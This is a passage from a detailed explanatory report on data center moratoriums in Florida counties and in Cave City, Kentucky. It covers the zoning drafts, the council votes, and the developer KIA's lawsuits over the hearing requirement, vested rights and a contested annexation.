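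Other counties were bolder. Walton County specifically cited SB 484 as the authority for its ordinance "banning data centers". Hernando County (2026), just south of Citrus, also cited the new law when it adopted a moratorium in June. It added that it was not an "impacted local government", but SB 180 uses that term for a county near a future hurricane, and the designation has no bearing on the restrictions left over from 2024. In *Data Center Discussion SB-484 & SB-180*, Nolen (2026) told a Putnam County official that Nassau County had invited a local government law firm to present on how the two laws fit together. The number of counties with moratoriums shows that many officials were willing to take the risk, but it would not help any of them much in court.

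The state has enforced SB 180 against local governments, though apparently not over a data center moratorium. Florida's Department of Commerce declared changes to the city of Ocoee's comprehensive plan "null and void", and an administrative law judge rejected the city's challenge in November 2025, according to FlaglerLive's *Judge Rejects City's Challenge to Controversial Home-Rule-Smothering Law Known as SB180* (2025). Attempts to overturn SB 180 have made little progress. In December 2025 a Leon County judge refused to block the law but let a lawsuit continue, according to WUSF's *Judge refuses to halt growth law* (2025). Judge Angela Dempsey dismissed most of the main complaint in March 2026 but let a few claims proceed, according to Hoodline's *Tallahassee Judge Guts Challenge to Florida Growth Law, but Fight Rages On* (2026), an AI-assisted report. No reported ruling addresses how SB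 180 and SB 484 interact.

### The ordinary test for a moratorium

SB 180 aside, Florida courts are lenient about moratoriums. The leading case is from Coral Springs, a city near Fort Lauderdale, which stopped processing site plans for townhouses and apartments for nine months while it reviewed its rules. The developer WCI Communities sued, arguing that the delay violated its constitutional rights and amounted to a temporary taking of its property. WCI lost at trial and on appeal.

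The appeal court's opinion in *WCI Communities v. City of Coral Springs* (Shahood, 2004) applied the rational basis test. A court first looks for a legitimate purpose that the government could have had. It then asks whether the government could rationally have believed that the moratorium would serve that purpose. If the answer is even debatable, the government wins, without having to prove that there was an emergency.

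Citrus County should pass this test easily. It wanted time to write its data center rules, and a halt on new approvals plainly serves that purpose. Twelve months is not much longer than nine. A challenger could repeat Hollins's point that staff had already finished a draft. That might matter under a stricter test, but here the county would only need to reply that a draft still has to go through review and hearings. Showing that commissioners were really responding to an angry crowd would not help a challenger either, because the court looks for a conceivable purpose and does not examine motives.

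Coral Springs changed its rules during the nine months, including those on parking, setbacks and landscaping. If SB 180 stops Citrus County from adopting stricter rules before its moratorium ends, a challenger could ask what the delay was for. Hernando County lets landowners apply for an exception if the delay would cause them extraordinary hardship, which helps to answer a claim that a moratorium is unfair to a particular owner. The title of Citrus County's ordinance mentions no such process.

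A moratorium that passed the test could still be invalid, because the test concerns only constitutional rights. Florida counties also may not adopt ordinances that conflict with state law, however reasonable, so a court would still have to decide what SB 180 means.

### Has anyone challenged the ordinance?

No legal challenge to the Citrus County moratorium has been reported as of early December 2026. Even Hollins, whose letter opposed the moratorium, did not mention SB 180.

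Anyone who lives or owns a business in Citrus County can sue under SB 180. A plaintiff whose complaint shows a violation is entitled to a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the moratorium while the case continues. A plaintiff who wins can also recover attorney fees. The county can avoid paying those fees if it announces within 14 days of receiving a written warning that it will repeal the moratorium, and then repeals it within another 14 days.

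Nobody has sued, most likely because nobody had much to gain. Deltona was exempt and then withdrew, and no other developer was known to be waiting. Residents could also sue, but most of those who spoke up wanted the moratorium. A company with a site and a tenant might sue if it decides that it cannot wait until May 2027.

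## Why did Cave City stop data center applications?

Cave City stopped data center applications because its zoning rules did not mention data centers, and the planning director took that to mean developers could build them on any commercial or industrial land. On May 11, four of the five city council members present voted down a draft that would have imposed conditions, largely because any developer who met them could have built without case-by-case approval. That left the city with no rules for data centers, and the moratorium was meant to hold off applications while planners wrote another draft.

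Cave City has about 2,400 people and covers four square miles of Barren County, in south-central Kentucky. It depends heavily on visitors to Mammoth Cave National Park. In April 2026, taxes on restaurant meals and overnight stays raised about $93,000 for its tourism commission, as Wilson (2026) reported in *Data center discussion looms over upcoming Cave City Council meeting*. New industry is rare. David Peterson, who heads a local utility called the Caveland Environmental Authority, listed the companies that had moved to the city, and the most recent had arrived in the 1990s. Mayor Dwayne Hatcher said local officials had long discussed how to rely less on tourism and farming, according to WNKY's *Cave City community reflects on Data Center-focused meeting*.

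### Rules that did not mention data centers

Cave City shares a planning commission with Barren County and two other cities, Glasgow and Park City. The commission's director, Kevin Myatt, said at a meeting on April 30 that because the zoning code did not mention data centers, "any commercial or industrial classification" would permit one without conditions (Brown, 2026, *Planning commission approves data center Cave City zoning change*).

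Hillsborough County, Florida, drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of omission in its own code. The answer normally depends on how a code treats uses it does not list. Nobody at the Cave City meetings seems to have challenged Myatt on this, although under a stricter reading opponents would have gotten most of what they wanted without a moratorium. KIA, the landowner that later sued the city, reads the code as Myatt does.

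Glasgow and Park City already had rules that allow data centers only in heavy industrial areas and only as a conditional use, according to Brown (2026), in *Data center-related ordinance on Cave City council agenda*. Outside those two cities and Cave City, Barren County has no zoning to limit where a data center may go.

### The two drafts

The planning commission's first text amendment would have made data centers a conditional use in Cave City too. The council approved it 6–0 on first reading on March 12, on a motion by Councilwoman Leticia Cline. The minutes record no discussion, according to Kentucky Industrial Alliance's *Verified Complaint and Petition for Declaratory Judgment* (2026), which gives the fullest history of the drafts. (A complaint is one side's account, but local news reports agree with it on the later votes.)

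The second reading was on the agenda for April 13 (Glasgow News 1, *Cave City Council to weigh zoning changes at Monday meeting*, 2026). Myatt asked the council to postpone it, and the council tabled it. If members had passed the measure that evening, data centers would have been a conditional use four weeks before KIA says it filed its plan.

Hatcher then got a different version. At his written request, the planning commission took up a second text amendment that made data centers a permitted use, though only in heavy industrial zones, which Myatt estimated at 14 percent of the city. "We just don't want to close the window of opportunity," Hatcher told the commissioners. They approved the draft on April 30, with five conditions:

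- The development must be able to produce at least 50 percent of the electricity that the site needs to operate.
- Cooling systems must be self-contained. They may not draw on the public water supply or discharge to it "without coordination with the local water utility provider" on the capacity needed to keep serving existing users.
- If the state board that approves sites for power generation and transmission has jurisdiction over a project, the developer must include a decommissioning plan in the application.
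- Any building that houses a data center must be at least 1,000 feet from any adjacent residential zoning district.
- Any such building must also be at least 200 feet from every property line.

The power condition was demanding because a 100-megawatt campus would have needed at least 50 megawatts of its own generation, which in practice means building a power plant next to the servers. The other conditions had gaps. The siting board deals with certain power plants and transmission lines, so a data center outside its jurisdiction would not have had to give the city a decommissioning plan, which sets out how an owner will dismantle a site when it closes. The water condition allowed a developer to use the public supply after "coordination", which does not clearly let the utility refuse. Cline thought this wording was too vague.

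Read literally, the 1,000-foot rule would not have applied to houses outside the city limits, because it measured the distance to a residential zoning district and land outside the city has no zoning. Much of Cave City's heavy industrial land is on its western side, on property the city annexed about two years earlier. A data center would have had to be 1,000 feet from a residential district inside the city but only 200 feet from the property line of a farmhouse just outside it.

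### Why the category mattered more than the conditions

Under the first draft, a developer would have had to go before the Board of Adjustments, a panel of citizens that rules on conditional uses. The board could have asked how much water and power the project would use, listened to the neighbors, and approved the project, added its own conditions, or refused it. The second draft removed that step, which Cline, writing before the May 11 meeting, called "our protection" and "our leverage."

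The five conditions could not replace the board, because they were the same for every project and a developer would know them in advance. A company that met all five could expect its permits however many people objected. None of the conditions dealt with noise, and the draft set no limit on the size of a data center or on how many the city would accept. In interviews that Z93 Country carried in *Cave City officials divided over data center moratorium decision* (2026), Cline herself asked what "two or three more data centers" would do to the power grid and the water system. Residents who did not want a data center near Mammoth Cave on any terms needed a board that could reject a project, and stricter conditions were of little use to them.

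Myatt defended the change at the May 11 meeting. He said board members might have "some arbitrary issues with a certain person" and a decision based on them could lead to a lawsuit, whereas clear written conditions treat every applicant alike. That concern is reasonable in a small city where people know one another. But a conditional use can also lead to a lawsuit. TenKey LandCo sued Simpson County, also in southern Kentucky, in January 2026 after the county made data centers a conditional use and confined them to heavy industrial zones.

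Opponents sometimes overstated the danger. WKU Public Radio's *Cave City leaders advance temporary ban on data center development* reported that local government would have "little to no control" over how a permitted data center operated, but the power and cooling conditions would have applied to every one of them. Cline told the station that data centers could take up "the majority of our city". Under the draft they could have used at most the 14 percent with heavy industrial zoning, or about 360 acres. (Without the draft, on Myatt's reading, they could have used the commercial land as well.)

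The city could also have had both protections by keeping all five conditions and sending each project to the board, but the draft before the council on May 11 did not include both.

### The vote on May 11

WNKY estimated that more than 200 people came to the meeting, and the crowd chanted "Cave City says no" until Hatcher called for order. The discussion lasted nearly two hours. City attorney Bobby Richardson told the council that data centers would face no restrictions unless it approved the zoning ordinance, as Wilson (2026) reported in *Cave City Council rejects data center zoning ordinance, approves one-year moratorium*. The council could not amend the draft itself. Any changes would have to go through the planning commission, which Myatt estimated would need 90 to 120 days.

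Two of the listed speakers supported having rules. Peterson said a developer would have to pay for any water and sewer upgrades. He also pointed to Tate, a company with ties to the data center industry that he credited with 400 jobs in Glasgow. Sammy Jo Estes, whose family has lived in the area for decades, warned that a no vote would let data centers move in freely. Nearly everyone council members called on from the audience opposed heavy industry of any kind, and they all mentioned the national park.

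Richardson and Estes were right that a no vote alone would leave the city unprotected, but a yes vote would not have protected it that night either, because the ordinance still needed a second reading. Cline proposed a third option, a moratorium on "accepting, processing and the approval of applications" for data centers and what she called high impact industrial uses. The council rejected the zoning draft 4–1 and then approved her motion 4–1. Beverly Ford, the sixth member, was absent.

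Members could have adopted the five conditions as a stopgap and also passed a moratorium, but nobody seems to have suggested it. The drawback for opponents is that data centers would have been a permitted use under the city's rules when the moratorium ended, and the council would have had to pass another text amendment to change that.

Councilman Denny Doyle was the only member to support the restrictions and the only one to oppose the moratorium. News reports of the May meetings give no reasons for his votes. The votes are consistent with the mayor's view that the city needed rules and did not need a moratorium, but Doyle may have had other reasons.

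In interviews that Z93 Country carried, Hatcher said data centers were "probably gonna be somewhere" in the area whatever the city did, so he wanted "guardrails" in place first. He believed that newer ones mostly generate their own electricity and recycle their water, though he admitted that he knew very little about how they operate. He did not support the moratorium but agreed that the city needed more information. He also felt that most people misread him as trying to force a data center on the city. He was partly responsible for the misunderstanding, because he had asked for the version that removed the public's main chance to object to a particular project and had told the planning commission that he wanted to keep an opportunity open.

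Cline, who owns a business in Cave City, took two positions that were not entirely consistent. She told WKU Public Radio that data centers might be acceptable as a conditional use if the developer promised to meet criteria residents were comfortable with, but she told WNKY that a data center did not fit the city's comprehensive plan or the region's identity, "period". The moratorium suited both positions because the city could use the year to write better rules or to find out whether it could lawfully keep data centers out. On May 11, Cline said that the council could have acted sooner, but that she had never thought anyone would want to put a data center in Cave City.

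### From a motion to a law in nine days

The May 11 vote approved the idea of a moratorium but did not stop any applications, because the city still needed an ordinance and two readings. According to WNKY's *Cave City data center debate*, the council first planned a special meeting on May 14 and the second reading at its regular June meeting. Instead, it held the first reading on May 18 and the second on May 20.

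On May 14, Richardson described the measure as a precaution. "As far as I know there is no applicant for such a facility," he said, adding that he knew of no potential litigation (Wilson, 2026, *Data center moratorium proposal heads to Cave City council vote*). KIA says it had filed a development plan three days earlier. The plan went to the joint planning commission, not the city, so Richardson may well not have known about it.

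Still, there were signs that developers were interested. KIA had written to Richardson before the May 11 meeting about possible ties between council members or speakers and the industries the zoning draft would affect. Local leaders told WKU Public Radio that developers had approached them. The report Z93 Country carried said a developer called Discovery was looking at Cave City, but that may be wrong, and KIA did not name the company it was dealing with in its complaint.

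At the May 18 meeting, some people wore T-shirts reading "Mammoth Cave is not for sale". The council took no formal public comment. Richardson asked those who wanted to speak whether they lived inside the city limits, and one person answered, "I live downstream from you." Hatcher replied that the council could make decisions only for the city. Cline worried that the meeting would be "shut down before we get to pass the moratorium". The council passed the moratorium on its first reading, 4–1.

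Many of the residents who had pushed for action thought this was not enough. WNKY's *Cave City advances first reading of Moratorium* reported that Kyle Ray wanted "a complete ban on all data centers" and Carl Thomas wanted voters to decide. Someone in the crowd shouted a motion for a permanent ban across the Mammoth Cave region, which the council had no power to impose. Niemeyer reported that Woodford County became the first Kentucky county with such a ban in September, and that its ban also covered landfills and large battery storage systems.

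The final vote on May 20 was again 4–1, with Doyle against and Ford absent. It was the only item on the agenda. The meeting lasted under three minutes according to WNKY's *Cave City approves one-year moratorium with second reading*, or five according to Wilson. Hatcher said afterward that he was not aware of any active data center applications in the city.

The council had good reason to hurry because, until the second reading, developers could still apply under rules that, as Myatt interpreted them, imposed no conditions. Citrus County gave developers two weeks' warning and was lucky that nobody seems to have used it. But in its hurry, the Cave City council passed the moratorium at two special meetings where the public could not formally speak, after residents had complained that officials made decisions without telling them. KIA has made the speed of the process part of its lawsuit.

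### What the ordinance covers

The ordinance defines a data center, or "IT Infrastructure Facility", as a site used primarily to store, manage, process or transmit digital data with servers and related equipment. Wilson (2026) explained in *Cave City council presses pause button on data center developments* that this includes server farms, cloud computing facilities and co-location centers. The definition excludes computer rooms that only support another business, so a hospital or a bank in Cave City can still install its own servers during the year. The title of Citrus County's ordinance includes no such exemption. The reported Cave City definition has no minimum size, so it would also cover a small co-location center in an empty shop.

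The moratorium also covers "high impact industries" associated with data centers, but the scope of that phrase is harder to judge. Cline's motion on May 11 covered high impact industrial uses generally, and some people in the room took it as a halt on heavy industry. Three days later, Richardson said the measure was narrow. If "associated" limits the phrase to businesses such as a power plant for the servers, an ordinary factory could still apply.

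For 12 months nobody may accept, review, process or approve an application to establish, build or expand one of these facilities. That includes applications for zoning permits, conditional use permits, site plans and building permits. The council can end the moratorium early or extend it. The ordinance has a severability clause, as Citrus County's does.

During the year, the planning commission must study what data centers would demand of local infrastructure, how they would affect the environment and whether they are compatible with nearby land uses. It must also work out which zones might suit them and what performance standards they should meet, and then propose rules to the council. The moratorium stops applications so that these zoning discussions can go on, although WNKY described it as a pause on "zoning discussions". In June the city set up a committee of Cline, Doyle and Councilman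 Andrew Bagshaw, who had publicly opposed a data center before the May 11 meeting, as Wilson (2026) reported in *New committee formed as Cave City data center lawsuit continues*.

Twelve months is much longer than the 90 to 120 days that Myatt had estimated for a revised draft. Cline said on May 18 that the city might have new rules in four months, after which the moratorium would no longer matter. The Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental group, had also published model zoning language for data centers that the planners could use. The extra time allows for studies and for another failed draft, but the city council probably took the length from the model it followed for the moratorium.

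That model was Meade County, on the Ohio River southwest of Louisville. Cline cited it when she proposed the moratorium, and after making her motion she handed Richardson a copy of the county's ordinance. Wilson dates Meade County's 12-month moratorium to January 2026, while WKU Public Radio puts it in 2025. Meade County officials had given much the same reason as Cave City, that their rules did not deal adequately with modern data centers.

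Meade County was in a stronger position, though. A developer there needed land rezoned from agricultural to light industrial, and the county's fiscal court, its governing body, refused after hundreds of residents turned out, according to the radio station Quicksie 98.3. In Cave City, a developer with industrial land needed no rezoning, on Myatt's reading, so the council had no request to refuse, and a moratorium was the only quick way to stop a project.

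More than a dozen local governments in Kentucky had adopted moratoriums by August 2026, according to WKMS's *A Kentucky county passes a data center moratorium* (2026). Mercer County's covers only unincorporated land, and the small city of Burgin was considering annexing the farmland where a developer wanted to build. Cave City's moratorium, by contrast, ends at the city limits, and the county beyond has no zoning. When a resident asked Barren County's fiscal court for a moratorium in June, County Attorney Mike Richardson said the county was not equipped to impose one, as Dix (2026) reported in *Barren County leaders discuss data center regulations during Fiscal Court meeting*. A developer could therefore move a project outside Cave City if it could get power and water there.

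## Can Cave City apply its moratorium to a developer that had already filed?

Cave City can probably apply its moratorium to KIA if the moratorium is valid. Kentucky courts have protected owners who had begun building or had an approved plan before the rules changed, and KIA claims neither in its lawsuit. KIA has a better chance with its arguments that the council needed a planning commission hearing before it could pass the moratorium and that much of the land never legally became part of the city. No ruling on these points had come to light by early December 2026.

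### KIA's project

KIA belongs to Mike Jones, Jared Whitworth and Joey Crist, according to a company statement that Glasgow News 1 published as *Kentucky Industrial Alliance issues data center statement* (2026). It owns 603.9 acres in and around Cave City and bought the core of that land, part of the old Branstetter farm on Doyle Avenue, in December 2024. KIA does not appear to plan to run a data center itself. It has given a developer, which it has not named, an option to buy the land and build one, but the developer is not obliged to buy.

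WNKY's *Lawsuit reveals Cave City Data Center proposal* described the June 8 lawsuit as the first public sign of a specific project. Three days later, *Development application raises new questions in Cave City data center debate* (Wilson, 2026) reported on planning documents. KIA's application to the joint planning commission covered about 381 acres. A draft economic study prepared for a company called Cave City DataCo I described a larger campus, the "Cave Point Commerce Center", with ten buildings and about 2 million square feet of space on roughly 600 acres, partly within the city. The study put the campus's capacity at 1,200 megawatts and assumed about 360 direct jobs and 300,000 gallons of water a day.

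The commonly cited cost, $4.8 billion, comes from trade press such as Techstrong.it's *AI Developer Sues Kentucky Town That Tried to Stop Data Center Project*. All these numbers are rough, and the draft study repeatedly labels its figures "planning-grade" estimates for internal review. If the 1,200 megawatts is right, the campus would use about as much electricity as 960,000 homes, based on a University of Kentucky guide (2026).

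About half of that power was supposed to come from a gas plant on the site and the other half from two cooperatives, Farmers RECC, which serves the area, and its supplier, East Kentucky Power Cooperative. KIA's application listed both among the bodies it had contacted. But the cooperatives said in a joint statement (WNKY, *Electric cooperatives release joint statement on recent Cave City data center developments*) that nobody had filed a data center project application with them for anywhere in Barren County, and that they were "not engaged in discussions with the developer". Both accounts can be true, since someone can tell a utility about a site without applying for 600 megawatts. Applying is only the first step toward a contract between the developer and both cooperatives, and the Kentucky Public Service Commission would then have to approve that contract.

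In May 2026 the project had land, an interested developer and a draft study, but no power supply. This affects KIA's claim that the project had gone too far for the city to stop it, but not whether the moratorium is lawful.

### A development plan or a two-page form?

The two sides disagree about what Kentucky Industrial Alliance (KIA) filed. KIA says in its complaint that it submitted a development plan to the planning commission on May 11, before the council met that evening. It also says that Kevin Myatt, the commission's director, confirmed "receipt and acceptance" in a letter two days later.

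The city's attorneys argued in their June 29 answer that KIA had submitted only a two-page application form, without the development plan, engineering drawings and other supporting materials that Cave City's ordinances require. The planning commission took the same position on July 1, acknowledging that it had received an application but saying that no plan came with it, according to Glasgow News 1's *Cave City moves to toss lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). Councilwoman Leticia Cline had made the point on social media the day after KIA sued. "They filed a permit but submitted no plans with it," she wrote, calling the filing "a gut reaction" to public opposition, as Wilson reported.

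The filing date is also unclear. The application that Wilson obtained is dated May 18. WNKY's *Development application details show Cave City project entered formal review process* also gives May 18 as the submission date but says the owner's certification was signed on May 11. KIA may have filed the form on May 11, and the commission may have logged it, or KIA revised it, a week later. The city accepts May 11 in its own motion. Both dates are before May 20, when the moratorium passed its second reading, so the difference probably matters little. If May 18 is right, though, KIA could no longer say that it filed before anyone had publicly mentioned a moratorium.

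The published evidence about the application's contents favors the city. Reporters have cited the acreage, the owner, the surveyor, the engineer and a list of agencies contacted, all of which would fit on a short form. The application is labeled "preliminary", and nobody has described a site layout or a drawing in it. KIA's best answer is that the commission took $2,655 in filing fees and acknowledged the application without, as far as anyone has reported, telling KIA that something was missing. Myatt's letter is attached to the complaint, so the judge can see whether Myatt accepted a plan or only confirmed receiving paperwork.

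The city uses this dispute to argue that KIA cannot sue. It says that if KIA never filed a valid plan, the moratorium did not stop anything and KIA has suffered no injury. This argument works well against KIA's request for a hearing on its plan. It is less convincing against the claim that the moratorium is invalid, because KIA owns industrial land in the city and cannot file even a complete data center plan for it until about May 2027.

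### Did the council need a hearing first?

KIA argues that the moratorium was really an amendment to the zoning text, which is subject to chapter 100 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (KRS), the state's planning law. As KIA describes KRS 100.211, a council must refer a proposed text amendment to the planning commission, which advertises and holds at least one public hearing, then makes a recommendation within 60 days. KRS 100.207 has similar requirements for new zoning regulations. Cave City's council did none of this before it passed the moratorium, so KIA says the ordinance was void from the start.

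The news accounts of the city's motion report no direct reply to this claim, only the general argument that KIA has suffered no injury. The planning commission did argue that no public hearing was necessary, but it meant a hearing on KIA's project. The city could argue that a moratorium only delays applications and does not change the text of the zoning code. KIA could reply that, under Myatt's reading of the code, an owner could build a data center on industrial land on May 19 but not on May 21, and that a measure with that effect is a zoning change whatever the council calls it.

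This is probably KIA's best argument against the moratorium itself. Kentucky's courts have been strict about planning procedure. In 1980 the state's Supreme Court held that "substantial compliance" with the rules for adopting a comprehensive plan, including the public hearing, was not enough, according to LexPlug's *Creative Displays, Inc. v. City of Florence*, a summary for law students. That case was about comprehensive plans, so it does not settle whether a moratorium needs a hearing. If one does, however, the packed council meetings in May would be a poor substitute. Courts elsewhere have voided votes over faulty notice too. Virginia's Court of Appeals threw out the rezonings for a giant data center complex next to the Manassas battlefield because the county had not properly advertised them, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *Virginia Court of Appeals Deals Blow to Data Center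 Complex*. (The trust was on the winning side.)

Cave City can also point to *Darlington v. Board of Councilmen of Frankfort*, a 1940 case in which Kentucky's highest court accepted that a city could pass an emergency ordinance to preserve the status quo until its general zoning rules were ready. That sounds much like a moratorium. But Frankfort was acting under an earlier zoning law, and chapter 100, which contains the hearing requirements KIA relies on, dates from 1966.

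Another section of chapter 100, KRS 100.201, *Interim and permanent land use regulations authorized* (Kentucky Revised Statutes, 2011), lets cities and counties enact "interim zoning or other kinds of growth management regulations" for up to 12 months, the length of Cave City's moratorium. To use that power, the local governments must have adopted their goals and at least the land use part of a comprehensive plan, and the planning commission must use the 12 months to finish the rest. Cave City already has permanent zoning, and council members talk about its comprehensive plan as a finished document. If the plan is finished, the section probably does not apply.

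The city could cite the section as evidence that state lawmakers regard a one-year pause as a normal planning tool. KIA could answer that lawmakers allowed temporary rules in one situation and, by implication, not in others. KIA did not cite the section in its complaint. If the city relied on it, the council would have trouble extending the moratorium, as the ordinance allows, because interim rules lapse after 12 consecutive months.

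A win on the hearing claim might not help KIA for long. The council could send the same moratorium or a new set of zoning rules to the planning commission and pass it after a hearing. KIA would have perhaps two or three months to file a complete plan and try to get it approved.

### Was the moratorium arbitrary or unfair?

KIA claims that the moratorium is arbitrary. Its main argument is that the council made no clear findings about why it needed a moratorium or why the draft zoning rules were inadequate, and did not connect the 12 months to any actual planning work. KIA also complains that the council could have adopted reasonable regulations on May 11 but chose "a full moratorium" instead.

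KIA's argument about planning work is weak, since the ordinance requires a study and new rules. The council also had an understandable reason to reject the draft, which would have let developers build without case-by-case approval. KIA's objection to the moratorium's length is stronger, since it is three or four times as long as Myatt had estimated for a revised draft, but it is hard to call a generous margin irrational. A Florida court upheld a nine-month moratorium under a very lenient test, though that ruling does not bind a Kentucky judge.

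KIA could use a later remark to argue that the moratorium was aimed at one company and was never a general pause to write rules. In June, Councilman Andrew Bagshaw announced that the council's new committee would "thoroughly review and evaluate the proposed data center project", as Wilson reported. But he was speaking a month after the vote, and on May 20 the mayor had said he was not aware of any active application. KIA would find it hard to prove that the council targeted its project if members may not have known about it.

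The due process claim has two parts. In the procedural part, KIA objects to the nine days between the moratorium's first mention and the final vote and to the lack of advance notice on May 11, and alleges that the council wanted to avoid opposition. But the Constitution generally does not entitle each affected owner to a hearing before a legislative body passes a rule that applies to everyone. If Kentucky law required a hearing here, KIA can win on that ground without relying on the Constitution.

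The other part is a "substantive" due process claim, which alleges that the government took away a protected right without adequate reason. KIA first has to show that it had such a right, and it relies on its vested rights argument to do so.

### What Kentucky requires for a vested right

KIA relies on *Perkins v. Joint City-County Planning Commission* (Gardner, 1972). Don Perkins bought about eight acres in Scott County in 1969, planning to turn the motel there into apartments and put a trailer park on the rest. In April 1970 the planning commission started a zoning "freeze" that restricted all unincorporated land in the county to farming. By then Perkins had spent about $10,000 on the motel and $2,000, plus his own crew's labor, on the trailer park. He also had a state health permit, but no tenants or trailers had arrived. The trial court ruled that he had to obey the new zoning. The Court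 of Appeals, then Kentucky's highest court, reversed.

The outcome is good for KIA, but the court's reasoning is not. The court held that merely planning a use, or buying land for it, is not enough to protect it. An owner needs "substantial construction" or substantial expenses "relating directly to the construction". When the court explained why Perkins qualified, it left out the price of the land. It compared the $12,000 he had spent on the work with the $29,000 that the whole conversion and trailer park would cost, so he had spent about 40 percent of the total.

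KIA's complaint lists two specific payments, $2,655 in fees and $2 million for 75.8 acres next to the Branstetter farm, which KIA says it needed to finalize the option agreement. The land purchase looks like the kind of spending that *Perkins* excludes. KIA would argue that this was more than an ordinary purchase, because it was a condition of a data center deal, and that KIA therefore "incurred substantial liability". That phrase comes from a legal treatise quoted in the opinion, but the treatise also requires the liability to relate directly to construction.

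Another problem with the $2 million is that, by KIA's own account, those 75.8 acres are outside the city limits, so the moratorium doesn't cover them. KIA still owns them and can presumably farm or sell them.

The remaining $2,655 relates directly to the project, but it is less than a ten-thousandth of one percent of $4.8 billion. By comparison, Perkins had paid two-fifths of his construction costs. Even if a judge counted the $2 million too, KIA would have spent only about 0.04 percent.

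KIA probably has other costs that it has not itemized. It refers to "extensive coordination and consultation", and it hired a surveyor and an engineering firm. It also agreed in 2025 to pay for moving graves off the site. A small amount of real work can be enough to create a vested right. In *Darlington*, a homeowner who wanted to open a florist's shop had only just started on the foundation when Frankfort adopted its zoning, and the court still found that she had a vested right. The court asked whether an owner had "in good faith substantially entered upon" the steps needed to finish. KIA could argue that surveys and engineering count as those steps. But much of this work would be just as useful for a factory, which KIA might still be allowed to build, and KIA has reported no construction on a data center.

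KIA also argues that filing first was enough, and a later case gives that argument some support. Two couples near Louisville submitted subdivision plans in June 1988, while the city of Anchorage was considering larger minimum lot sizes. The planning commission approved the plans in September, and the city adopted the new rules in November. In *Conley v. City of Anchorage*, Howerton (1990) held that the approvals stood because a commission must apply the rules in force, not rules a city is only considering. By that logic, Myatt's commission could not have refused KIA's application between May 11 and May 20 just because a moratorium was coming.

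But the couples in *Conley* had their approvals before the rules changed, while KIA had at most nine days to get its own. A planning commission was unlikely to review a 381-acre industrial plan in that time, even if the plan was complete. None of these Kentucky decisions protects an owner who had only filed. A judge could extend them to KIA, perhaps on the ground that a developer who files a complete plan under clear rules deserves an answer under those rules, but KIA would first have to show that its filing was complete.

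If the judge upholds the moratorium, KIA wants an order requiring the commission to hear its plan under the old rules anyway. The commission has said it will take no further action on the application until the litigation is over.

### What courts decided elsewhere in 2026

Developers who sued in similar disputes in other states have won little in court, though one county rescinded its moratorium before a judge ruled. In October a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a challenge to Nashville's moratorium by DC BLOX, which wants to build next to the city's zoo. The judge found the company inconsistent about the kind of property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the company could refile. Byrom (2026), in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*, counted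 only three of nine claims as dismissed, while Akers, in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*, called the suit "largely dismissed". DC BLOX had argued, as KIA does, that it had a vested right because the rules allowed a data center when it applied. Nashville's zoning administrator later agreed that the old rules governed the project, citing a Tennessee law on vesting, but opponents appealed and the project suffered a setback at a zoning board hearing on December 3, according to Elliott (2026) in *Nashville Zoo-area data center faces setback, but another appeal awaits*. In Missouri, a developer's company was denied an injunction against Greene County's moratorium, according to Drew (2026) in *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case*. A Texas judge dismissed a suit by developers who said that Hood County had automatically approved their concept plan,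 according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026). Hill County, also in Texas, rescinded its moratorium after two weeks because a developer had sued for $100 million, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. That developer said it had spent 16 months and nearly $1 million on its project, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026).

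### The cemetery and the second lawsuit

On June 30, KIA filed another suit, asking the court to void the annexation that brought the Branstetter land into Cave City. The city had annexed about 245 acres in September 2024 with written consent from Branstetter Family Holdings, the owner at the time. Kentucky allows this simplified procedure only if every owner of the land consents in advance, and KIA says one owner did not (Wilson, 2026, *Second lawsuit seeks to void Cave City annexation*).

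The missing consent concerns the Shaw Cemetery, a burial plot of less than a tenth of an acre inside the farm. The plot has had its own deed since 1902, and KIA contends that the Branstetter company never owned it. If so, the company could not consent to annexing it, and the city should have used the standard annexation process, which requires more notice and hearings. KIA now holds title to the cemetery through a default judgment. It dates that judgment to December 1, 2024, which was a Sunday and nearly three weeks before KIA says it bought the farm, so the date may be a mistake. Either way, KIA did not own the plot when the Branstetter company signed its consent in April 2024.

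KIA would gain much more from winning this suit than from winning the one over the moratorium. If the court voids the annexation, the 245 acres would return to the unzoned county, where neither the moratorium nor any data center rules the council adopts later would apply. KIA would still need power, water and state permits. The application also covers the Hughes and Wright properties, and any of that land already inside the city before the annexation would stay under the moratorium.

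The argument has obvious weaknesses. KIA also claims that the annexation ordinance left the cemetery out, creating an unannexed "island" in the middle of the site. If the city never annexed the cemetery, it is not clear why it needed the cemetery owner's consent. KIA replies that the city wanted one unified industrial site and would not have annexed the rest without the cemetery. That is hard to believe, because the cemetery makes up about 0.04 percent of the land. A judge who found a defect might exclude only the cemetery and leave the rest of the site in the city.

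KIA has also benefited from the annexation it is attacking. The land got its heavy industrial zoning in the same process, and on June 20, ten days before suing, KIA said publicly that it had relied on that zoning when it invested. City attorney Bobby Richardson recalled that the owners "asked to be annexed" and that the council unanimously agreed (Wilson 2026, *Richardson rebuts conflict claims during Cave City meeting*). A court may be reluctant to let a company rely on a city's zoning for 18 months and then deny that the land was ever in the city. But if the law requires every owner's consent for the simplified procedure, KIA's reasons for raising the defect late may not matter.

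Richardson's role is awkward for the city because in 2025 he petitioned the county on KIA's behalf for permission to move the graves. He angrily denied having a conflict of interest and said that, to his knowledge, nobody in city government had known what KIA would build. The city hired an outside firm, English, Lucas, Priest & Owsley, to handle the litigation. Both the city and KIA deny a rumor that city officials signed nondisclosure agreements with KIA, and the Kentucky League of Cities retracted a statement that they had, according to Glasgow News 1's *KLC admits fact-checking error in Cave City NDA article* (2026).

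### Where the lawsuits stand

The court scheduled a hearing for July 20 on KIA's request for a preliminary injunction against the moratorium. No account of that hearing has surfaced. KIA does not seem to have won the injunction, because it was still asking for one on August 24, when the attorneys appeared before Judge John T. Alexander.

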